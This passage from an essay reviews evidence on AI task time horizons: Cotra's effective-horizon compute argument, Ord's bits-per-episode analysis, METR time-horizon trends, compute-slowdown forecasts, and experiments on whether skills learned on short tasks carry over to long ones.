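Real episodes fall within this range. Ord notes that the first version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens on a competition mathematics problem, and a later version used about 23,000. He guesses that OpenAI's o3 wrote about a million tokens on software tasks that take people an hour and a half.

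If a skill takes B bits to learn and each episode provides one bit, the compute needed is B × (tokens per episode) × (FLOP per token). This is Cotra's formula, with episode length as the horizon and B as the number of samples. Compute is therefore proportional to episode length only if B stays the same as episodes get longer. B may increase, because a longer task usually contains more to learn. A longer task also tends to have a lower pass rate, so each episode provides less than a full bit.

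John Schulman, who worked on the digit-labelling experiment, and others at the AI company Thinking Machines found indirect evidence that outcome rewards supply very little information. Their *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) tests a method that freezes a model and trains a small add-on instead. They trained the smallest add-on for an eight-billion-parameter model, which had 3 million parameters, on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. The rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits, and the add-on did as well as training the whole network. In supervised training on large datasets, small add-ons ran out of capacity and fell behind. This contrast fits the one-bit argument, although a small add-on might also be enough because the model needed only a simple change in behaviour.

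Thinking Machines also calculated that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, trained on 5.3 million episodes. At one bit per episode, that is 5.3 million bits. Text with 3 bits per token would hold that much information in about 1.8 million tokens, or roughly a dozen novels. If all bits were equally useful, it would be hard to explain why so few made such a difference to the model's reasoning.

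### What a bit is worth

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel divides the efficiency of training into two parts:

bits per FLOP = (samples per FLOP) × (bits per sample).

Long episodes reduce the first part, and a low pass rate reduces the second, even if an episode is only one token long. The table compares the −log₂ p bits a model learns when given the correct token with what it learns when told only whether its own guess was right.

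| Chance of guessing right | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 99 in 100 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Once a model's pass rate is above 50 percent, pass-or-fail rewards are more informative than examples. But Patel argues from scaling laws that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute. Getting from 1 in 100,000 to near certainty takes five of these improvements, and going from 50 percent to near certainty is only about a third of the last one. So a model should learn from examples until it succeeds fairly often, and only then switch to outcome rewards.

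Patel also concedes that the few bits from reinforcement learning are unusually valuable. Predicting internet text teaches a model to do useful work only indirectly, and published text rarely includes the thinking that led someone to notice and correct a mistake. A score for completing the task measures what the developer wants.

Beren (2026), an AI researcher who at first agreed with Ord, takes this argument further in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*. He points out that reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten updates, which next-word prediction can't do. He thinks most of the bits in next-word prediction are noise for any particular task, since few words affect whether the task succeeds.

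Beren supports this by comparing reinforcement learning with training a model to predict every token in its own successful attempts. The second method supplies many more bits than a pass or a fail, yet it usually works less well. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because imitating only the successes also discards any useful information from the failures. Beren calls his explanation speculative.

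He agrees with Patel that outcome rewards can't supply enough bits to teach a model from scratch. Companies therefore add an intermediate stage, in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the work they will later reward. This raises the pass rate and reduces the number of bits that reinforcement learning has to supply.

B can therefore be small, which matters for forecasts of training compute. In the example above, 5.3 million episodes of 1,000 tokens would take about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and 5.3 million episodes of a million tokens about 5 × 10²⁴. Cotra's estimate for the short-horizon case was 10³¹ FLOP, higher mainly because she assumed a far larger model that needed 6.5 × 10¹⁴ samples. An episode a thousand times longer still takes a thousand times as much compute, but a long horizon is feasible if only a small part of the training needs it. Nobody knows whether a few million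 episodes would be enough to teach a skill that takes people months to exercise.

Ord gives several reasons for caution about his argument. One bit per episode is the maximum a model can learn, and next-word prediction may teach far less than its own maximum. Scores for partial success can carry more than one bit. He also suspects that the shortage of information mostly limits the breadth of what models learn, so that reinforcement learning makes them much better at the tasks companies choose but does little for other tasks.

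Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* examines how OpenAI's reasoning models improved with more compute. To match the gain from letting a model think 100 times longer, a developer typically had to use 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. *How well does RL scale*, a version of the essay for an online forum, estimates that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next would take a millionfold increase in this compute. That figure combines several rough estimates, and it can't be attributed to the horizon alone, since none of the data came from an experiment that varied only episode length. A fixed shortage of bits would multiply the compute needed for every improvement by the same factor, without making returns diminish any faster. Returns would diminish faster if harder tasks needed ever longer episodes, as they often do.

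### How long a task can models complete?

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains how to calculate a finished model's task time horizon. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs each model about eight times on each one, and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

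| Model | Date | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reported November 2026 | About a work week |

The figures up to Opus 4.6 are METR's, as reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The final figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information on METR's newest update. METR published that update on 20 November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It uses a different set of tasks, so the final row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

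By one estimate, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the same release, put recent growth at about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), up from threefold before 2024. Faisal gives the same doubling time for the November update.

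A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent and 27 minutes at 80 percent. These figures imply a b of about 0.58, which would put the 90 percent time horizon at about seven minutes. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50 percent standard doesn't show whether a model is reliable, and that the measurements cover only software.

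The estimates for the best models are also very uncertain. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had too few failures to put a firm upper limit on its ability. It was therefore unclear whether progress had really sped up in early 2026. The new tasks should help, although Kinniment and colleagues warn in the full title of their update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

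In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises METR's tasks because a computer can score all of them, none involve working with other agents, and few carry a severe penalty for mistakes. He also thinks METR timed too few people, and that those people were too similar to its own staff. METR had already acknowledged the problems with the tasks, and its latest update includes some work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

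Records from inside AI companies suggest much shorter time horizons. OpenAI claims that AI agents now complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in its own research work (TechRadar, *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*).

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
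| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A logistic curve fitted to the October figures gives a 50 percent time horizon of a little over two hours, compared with a work week in METR's tests. But the rate of improvement looks similar. The horizon doubled about twice in the seven months from March to October, or once every three to four months.

The results are worse at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates the 80 percent time horizon on real internal tasks at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes for Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark extrapolations predicted. The horizons differ in length partly because METR's task times are for generally skilled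 programmers, and someone who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster.

### Has compute grown in proportion?

If the compute needed to reach a time horizon h is proportional to h^x, then

x = log(yearly growth in effective compute) / log(yearly growth in time horizon).

An x of 1 means that effective compute grows in proportion to time horizon. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms make each FLOP three times as useful, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold a year, so x is log(15)/log(8), or about 1.3. The table also calculates x for effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year, the figure in Astral Codex Ten's review of Cotra's forecast.

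| Doubling time | Yearly growth in time horizon | x if effective compute grows 10.7 times | x if it grows 15 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 4 months | 8 times | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 89 days | 17 times | 0.83 | 0.95 |

If effective compute grows as time horizon to the power x, the recent doubling times all give values of x fairly close to 1, which seems to support Cotra's assumption, but small differences in x have large effects. A tenfold longer time horizon takes 9 times as much effective compute if x is 0.95 and 200 times as much if x is 2.3.

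The inputs are also weak. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published how much compute they used to train their 2026 models, so the growth rate for training compute is an extrapolation. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary even more. Some of the increase in time horizons also comes from letting models generate more tokens while they work, which requires no extra training.

A deeper problem is that any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years will fit a power law, even if neither affects the other. Companies spent the extra compute on larger models and more data as well as on longer episodes. The average effective horizon of training may hardly have changed while the task time horizon grew a thousandfold, because most training was still next-word prediction. So an x near 1 is compatible with her assumption but doesn't test it.

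A better comparison holds the algorithms fixed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) does this with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but were trained in nearly the same way. The researchers ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and otherwise inferred time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. After allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained 91 percent of the remaining variation, or 95 percent when the researchers also adjusted for models that had used their compute inefficiently.

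The slope was about 0.454, so with fixed algorithms the compute needed rises as the time horizon to the power 1/0.454, or about 2.2. Doubling the time horizon takes 4.6 times as much compute, and increasing it tenfold takes about 160 times as much, so the relationship is far from proportional. This result agrees well with the row for a seven-month doubling time, which covers the period when companies relied mainly on the kind of training these models had.

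Since then, time horizons have grown faster than expected from this slope. With a slope of 0.454, an eightfold increase in time horizon in a year requires about a hundredfold increase in effective compute. If training compute grows fivefold that year, algorithms have to become about 20 times as efficient. Whitfill and colleagues estimated from the earlier trend that algorithms became 3.5 times as efficient each year, with a confidence interval from about 2 to 37 times.

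A more likely explanation is that reinforcement learning changed the slope. Companies started with very little of it, so they could multiply it many times without adding much to the total cost of training. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of the compute budget. Ord made the same argument from his scaling estimates. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026 suggests the slowdown hadn't happened yet.

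### What if compute growth slows?

Whitfill and colleagues built their slope into a forecast. Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A. In the second, algorithms improve through experiments, which also take compute, E:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here β describes how much harder it gets to find new ideas, and λ how much extra experiments help. When experimental compute grows steadily, the second equation soon settles into a state where algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experimental compute both grow in step with the total, then

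growth rate of Y = 0.454 × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of total research compute.

Whitfill and colleagues take an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β from other work, which gives a multiplier of about 0.89. If compute grows fivefold a year, the time horizon would then grow about 4.2-fold a year, doubling roughly every six months. With fixed algorithms, doubling the time horizon takes much more than twice the compute, but the horizon grows nearly as fast as compute because more compute also improves the algorithms.

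In this model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the forecast date for a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability moves from 2029 to 2033. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

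The data also weakly suggest that extra compute has less effect on the time horizon at larger scales. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, their estimate of the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon at a 50 percent success rate grew from two years to seven.

Progress has already been faster than the early part of this forecast predicted. Starting from GPT-5's three hours in August 2025, a seven-month doubling time would give a 40-hour time horizon around October 2027. According to the November 2026 reports, models reached a horizon of about one work week a year sooner than that. If growth in the time horizon stays proportional to growth in compute, shortening the doubling time from seven months to four requires research compute to grow 75 percent faster than before.

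The forecast also assumes that only compute limits the search for better algorithms, so it rules out AI systems speeding up progress by doing more of the research. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth would still reduce the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent, rather than 50.

AI labour could make a much larger difference. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR study which found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think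 increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. If METR is right, a slowdown in compute would delay longer time horizons by less than Whitfill and colleagues predict.

### Tasks that are easy to check

A model's time horizon also depends heavily on how easily it can check its own work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the 50 percent time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about four, and thinks well over a hundred is plausible. As of March 2026, he put the time horizon on such tasks between a month and several years for a model whose running costs were similar to a person's wages. He estimated a much shorter horizon at 90 percent reliability.

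He based this partly on his own trials. In two software projects that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years, AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. The code quality was low, and the agents sometimes stopped too early or chose poor priorities. On a third task, improving an already well-optimised piece of AI research, they made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress, mostly because they had trouble finding good ideas. The factor of 20 is an informed guess, since it rests on one person's judgments about a few tasks that he chose not to identify.

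Redwood Research explains the result by how the agents work. An agent can write a set of tests, change the program, run the tests, and keep whatever helps. A bad decision does little damage because the next round of tests is likely to expose it. The tests also give companies an easy source of rewards for training the model, but the author thinks checking during the work helps more. He estimates that a model does much better on tasks it can check itself than on tasks only its developers can check. The gap between tasks only developers can check and tasks nobody can easily check is smaller.

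The factor of 20 between the model's two time horizons complicates any comparison with compute. If time horizons grow eightfold a year, a 20-fold increase takes about 17 months, during which effective compute would grow roughly 50-fold. But that difference exists within one model, so it required no extra training.

One reply to the estimate was that easily checked tasks may not have such long horizons. The proposed measure of a large project's horizon was how long each person would need to work on it if an unlimited supply of people took turns. For example, someone helping to copy an existing program can pick a failing test, see how the original behaves, fix that one problem and leave. A large team might finish the program this way even if nobody stayed for more than a few days. Their code would probably be hard to maintain and full of mistakes that the tests didn't cover, much like the agents'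 code. Both sides of the exchange thought it reasonably likely that these tasks had a horizon of a few days or a week by this measure.

One problem with the definition is that very short shifts might be enough for almost any task, given enough people and no limit on cost. A version that came out of the exchange therefore caps total labour at about a hundred times what the task would normally take. The definition is still closer to Cotra's concept than METR's measure is, because it depends on how soon someone can tell whether a change has helped. For software with good tests, that takes minutes, even if a person would need years to write the software. A research project whose first useful result arrives after a year may take fewer hours of work and still have a much longer effective horizon.

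## Can skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones?

If skills learned on short tasks also work on long ones, developers may need little long-horizon training, however expensive it is. In a 2022 online discussion, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a fairly common view that training cost rises roughly in proportion to the horizon. On this view, AI systems would be relatively bad at long tasks, and transformative AI might arrive later than their skill at short tasks suggests.

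Some who disagreed thought almost every long task gives plenty of early feedback to anyone who knows what to look for. Others accepted that AI would be worse at long tasks but pointed out that people are too, so AI wouldn't be at much of a disadvantage. Another argument was that most long-range planning is short-range reasoning about distant matters. For example, a manager planning a factory for 2035 estimates demand, notices a flaw in the plan, and revises it. Each step takes her minutes or hours, and she could have learned it on much shorter projects.

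Christiano mostly agreed with this account of planning. He noted that language models already understood a good deal about how events unfold over long periods, despite having only learned to predict the next token. But he thought long horizons would still hold AI back on complex skills that nobody can judge quickly, though he didn't say how many such skills there are. He gave forming new concepts, organising information in one's head, and coming to understand a field deeply as possible examples. A scientist, for instance, may not learn for years whether her way of thinking about a problem was fruitful.

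### If every step is equally likely to succeed

The simplest model treats a long task like the combination lock: each step succeeds with the same probability p and a single mistake ruins the attempt, so the chance of completing n steps is p^n. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to get the length at which the success rate falls to s:

n = ln(s)/ln(p).

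| Success per step, p | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

On a test of single steps, going from 99 to 99.9 percent accuracy looks like a tiny improvement, but it makes the 50 percent length ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that short tests can make progress seem slower than it is. If the model is right, developers don't have to train on long tasks, because halving the single-step error rate doubles the length of task a system can complete.

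The model assumes that mistakes are independent, that they do not become more likely as a task goes on, and that the system never corrects them. It also assumes that long tasks involve only the kinds of steps found in short ones.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's measurements, measuring task length in minutes of human work instead of steps and assuming an equal chance of failure in each minute. If T is the agent's 50 percent time horizon, which Ord calls its half-life, its chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/T). An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work would have a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work.

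This curve fitted the data about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. It implies that a model's 80 percent time horizon is about a third as long as its 50 percent one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was a quarter as long (15 minutes versus 59), which Ord considered within the margin of error. Other results fit the prediction less well. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that models' 80 percent horizons were a quarter to a sixth as long as their 50 percent ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 80 percent horizon was nearly eleven times shorter.

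The people METR tested also did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks that take an hour and a half, which implies 6 percent success on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20 percent of those. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the figures mix people of different ability. The data are also weak evidence that people are bad at long tasks, because METR's testers, according to the AI Futures Project, tended to give up after a while, having little reason to spend months on an artificial task.

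In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate. He had been persuaded by Gus Hamilton's analysis of the same data, which used a more flexible curve:

chance of success = 2^(−(t/T)^k).

A k of 1 means the failure rate is constant, and a k below 1 means it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table compares three agents that all have a 50 percent time horizon of one hour.

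| Task length | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

A lower k raises an agent's success rate on long tasks but lowers it on short ones. With k at 1, an agent with a one-hour horizon is 99 percent reliable on tasks of up to 52 seconds. With k at 0.6, that limit drops to about three seconds. Ord warns that the data can't settle what happens at such high reliability.

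They also can't show that failure becomes less likely during a task, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of fifteen minutes. The failure rate is constant within every task. The agent completes 45 percent of one-hour tasks and 36 percent of two-hour tasks, whereas a single constant rate that matched the one-hour result would give 20 percent at two hours. The failure rate seems to fall only because nearly all the successes at two hours are on easy tasks.

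Repeated attempts can help tell the explanations apart. If failure rates are constant within tasks, an agent is as likely to succeed twice in a row at a one-hour task as to succeed once at a comparable two-hour task. The two successes should be less likely than the single one if the failure rate falls as a task goes on, and more likely if it rises. Zhao found no model in METR's data whose failure rate clearly fell. In METR's older dataset, the rate seemed to rise for all five of the best models. In the newer one, it seemed to rise for three of the five leading models with suitable data, but no leading model showed a clear rise when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on.

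Zhao's method relies on many assumptions that can't be tested with the data. Even if they hold, the agents may not be getting worse as they work, because a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an AI. To find out, researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths.

### How mistakes lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues did this with a simple task. They gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, and added that number to a running total. The model didn't need to plan or use outside knowledge, so making the task longer only added more of the same work.

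All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. Even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant 99 percent accuracy per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50 percent until turn 69.

To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns shown to the model. Even with every earlier answer corrected, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the record was part of the problem. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record had no mistakes, but they also did worse when it contained some.

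This may be a side effect of short-horizon training. Next-word prediction teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, and after a series of wrong answers, the most natural continuation may be another wrong answer. Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that rewards for success may have weakened the tendency to continue the text in the same way. Or these models may do better because their software removes their earlier reasoning from the record. Removing the history also helped the other models, which suggests that fixing the problem may not require longer training.

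The researchers then asked models to add up many numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 handled 2,176 steps with at least 80 percent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the simple formula, GPT-5's result implies about 99.99 percent accuracy per step. That is enough for long calculations, but the task leaves out much of what makes real projects difficult, including choosing what to do next, and models get no credit for repairing a mistake.

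### Skills that work at any length

The AI Futures Project argues that people handle long projects with a few general skills: memory, organisation, planning, and learning how to learn. Its example is Mark Zuckerberg, who built Facebook over twenty years by working on one stage at a time, such as programming the website, raising money and hiring staff. He needed many smaller skills and the ability to combine them, but no separate skill for twenty-year projects. A system that acquired such skills on projects lasting a week could use them on projects lasting a decade.

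In the step model, a system that can repair its mistakes can complete much longer tasks. If it makes a mistake in 1 percent of steps and repairs 90 percent of its mistakes, only 0.1 percent of steps cause lasting damage, and its 50 percent length rises from 69 steps to 693. But a system can repair only the mistakes it notices, and noticing them is much easier in well-tested software than in research.

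The group expects time horizons to grow faster and faster as systems acquire these skills. An increase from one second to one day and an increase from one year to 100,000 years are both about 100,000-fold, but the group expects the first to require more new skills. Time horizons that grow at a steady or slowing rate while companies keep increasing their investment would be evidence against this. Another piece of evidence would be an agent that handles a day's work reliably but fails at a week of similar days more often than its daily failure rate predicts.

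The time horizons METR measures have recently been growing faster, as the argument predicts, but the growth of reinforcement learning and AI's own help with research could also explain this.

Tests of individual agents give mixed evidence. When *Odysseys* (2026), a set of long tasks on real websites, raised Claude Opus 4.6's limit from 100 steps to 200, the share of tasks the model completed perfectly rose from 44.5 to 76.5 percent. So many of the attempts that ran out of steps at 100 must still have been recoverable. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), by contrast, agents that reasoned one step at a time made short-sighted choices early and rarely recovered. Agents that looked ahead and compared whole sequences of actions recovered much more often. It seems that step-by-step reasoning doesn't automatically produce good planning, though a suitable search procedure can partly make up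 for this.

Agents still get worse when researchers lengthen the same kind of task. In simulated physical tasks in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), Claude 4 Sonnet and a small version of GPT-5 both succeeded over 90 percent of the time at the shortest length and under 10 percent at the longest. Newer models have the same difficulty. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for working 3D worlds in which one event has to cause the next. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score with 13 stages was about a fifth of its score with only a few. The score fell much less when the model ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so part of the ability to work on long tasks comes from the software around the model.

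Even a small constant error rate makes success decline as tasks get longer, so a decline doesn't refute the AI Futures Project's argument. But it does suggest that current systems don't yet fully have the general skills. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 77 long computer tasks and attributes much of the difficulty to keeping up productive work, preserving progress, and turning partial solutions into finished ones.

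### Evidence from forecasting

In forecasting, skill at short range can be a poor guide to skill at long range. In *Temporal horizons in forecasting*, Aceituno, Miller and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks to predict the next state of a changing system, such as a swinging double pendulum. To predict further ahead, the network uses its own prediction as the new starting point and predicts again. The training horizon is the number of these steps whose errors are counted in training. It is closer to a reward horizon than to Cotra's effective horizon length.

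In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error of 0.1 percent doubles at every step, it exceeds 100 percent after ten steps. A network trained on single steps can therefore look very accurate and still be useless for forecasting ten steps ahead.

Aceituno and colleagues compared networks trained over a short horizon with networks trained over a long one. The short-trained networks are more accurate at short range, but less accurate at long range by a larger margin. They prove that the ratio of the long-range loss to the short-range advantage grows exponentially with the gap between the two training horizons if the system being modeled is chaotic, and linearly if it repeats in a regular cycle. The proof applies only to networks that already approximate the system well. In experiments on four systems, the ratio rose as expected, though the results for one were too noisy to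 show how fast.

They also found that long horizons make training harder. Training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its error, and it can get stuck at a local minimum, where every small change increases the error even though better parameters exist elsewhere. The number of local minima grows with the horizon, again exponentially in chaotic systems, so training is more likely to get stuck. Training over the longest possible horizon is therefore not always best, even when the goal is long-range accuracy.

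These results probably apply only weakly to language models that act as agents. Aceituno and colleagues' networks receive only their own last prediction as input, while a language model can reread everything that has happened. An agent that changes a program and runs it also sees what the program does, which can stop a small error from growing unnoticed. And while a forecast has to match a single future, many different programs can do the same job. The results matter more when a model has to predict far ahead without feedback, such as how a market will respond to a product over five years. Sinha's running totals fall between these two cases, because the model's earlier answers become part of its input.

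Training on long tasks improved performance on short ones in forecasting, but it doesn't always. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) trained agents on recorded attempts of different lengths. Agents trained on longer recordings learned to persist after a setback, but also to keep working on things that were already finished. On one simple task, an agent trained on medium-length recordings succeeded in five of eight attempts, while one trained on recordings twice as long succeeded in three and took nearly twice as many turns. Eight attempts are too few to settle the matter. In its failures on another simple task, the agent often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting problem, and broke the script while trying to fix it.

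### Agents on tasks longer than their training

In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on four-step workflows and tested it on longer ones. At each step, the model had to choose between two operations on tables of data and write the command correctly. A full view showed the model the contents of every table produced so far, while a compact view showed the contents of only the tables needed for the correct next operation.

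| Steps in the workflow | Completed, full view | Completed, compact view |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 of 20 | – |
| 8 | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 16 | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

In 16-step workflows with the full view, the model's accuracy after the fourth step was 50.4 percent, no better than guessing between the two options. In 8-step workflows it was 68.8 percent. Four steps at that accuracy give a success rate of 0.688⁴, or 22 percent, close to the 5 in 20 that Nie and colleagues observed. So the simple formula works quite well here, but only with the accuracy measured on the longer tasks. Using the model's perfect record on four-step workflows would have wrongly predicted success every time.

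The model had evidently learned how to perform a step, but not how to find the relevant information among a growing number of tables. The compact view reveals part of the answer, so its result shows how well the model could do with well-selected information, not that it can select that information itself. Training directly on 16-step workflows raised the full-view result to 17 of 20. A newer model with 27 billion parameters completed 16 of 20 without training on these workflows, which suggests that broad training can sometimes substitute for practice on tasks of the same length.

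Other experiments also found that accuracy fell sharply just beyond the training length. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026), networks scored only on their final answer were at or near chance on sequences twice as long as any they had trained on. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) found that ordinary step-by-step reasoning was much less accurate on calculations longer than those in training. A model that split each calculation into smaller ones and solved them separately stayed accurate for most of the range, and failed only on the longest calculations, where some of the pieces were longer than anything in its training.

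*Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar idea to extend a model's reasoning much further. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only answers given within a length limit, so a model learns to stop early. If it continues, its reasoning often becomes repetitive. Earlier attempts to fix this usually stopped helping at three or four times the training length. Wu and colleagues instead had their model reason for a while, write a summary of a paragraph or two, discard the rest, and continue from the summary. Each round resembled what the model had practised, however many rounds there were.

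A four-billion-parameter model trained with a budget of 16,000 tokens had an accuracy of 40 percent on problems from a mathematics competition when it used that same budget. Its accuracy rose to nearly 70 percent with 512,000 tokens, 32 times as many. Of these results, this is the strongest evidence that skills carry over to longer work. But the model used the extra tokens on the same short problems, and a two-paragraph summary can hold most of what matters in a competition problem. A large software project depends on far more details, and the model may be unable to predict which of them it will need later.

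Agents that gather information can also benefit from more turns than they had in training. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), agents trained on at most 20 turns kept their advantage over agents trained by another method when both had 50 turns. Their training had rewarded them for becoming more certain of the answer, which is useful in tasks of any length.

*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* comes closest to isolating the effect of task length during training. Its tasks had the same decision rules and differed only in how many actions they required. Increasing the length alone made training unstable, because the agents had trouble finding successful sequences of actions and working out which actions had mattered. Reducing the horizon stabilised training and was associated with better performance across different lengths. For these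 tasks, training on long horizons from the start would have been more expensive and less effective.

### Choices that take a long time to judge

None of these experiments directly tests the skills that Christiano thought might need a long horizon. The closest evidence comes from *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tests how well models choose between ways of continuing a long task. The models were less accurate when a choice's consequences appeared later in the task. Letting them reason for longer made little difference. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, accuracy changed by −0.2 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and +2.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna, two OpenAI models. They already reasoned longest about the choices they found hardest.

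If planning were only short-range reasoning about distant matters, more of that reasoning should have helped. The models may lack a kind of judgment that people acquire by seeing the outcomes of many projects. But the later work may also have depended on facts that nobody could have known when the choice was made, in which case no amount of training would help much. Comparing the models with experienced people on the same choices would help distinguish these explanations.

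Learning to organise information over time may also benefit from training on longer tasks. In *From Player to Master* (2026), a model learned to keep notes on its guesses about a game and revise them after each round. Training over five turns produced better results than training over two, and the gap widened as play went on. For this skill, the training had to be long enough for the model to see some of its guesses fail. But five turns is still very short, and the notes remained useful in games that ran well beyond that.

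## Could AI trained over short horizons transform the economy or science?

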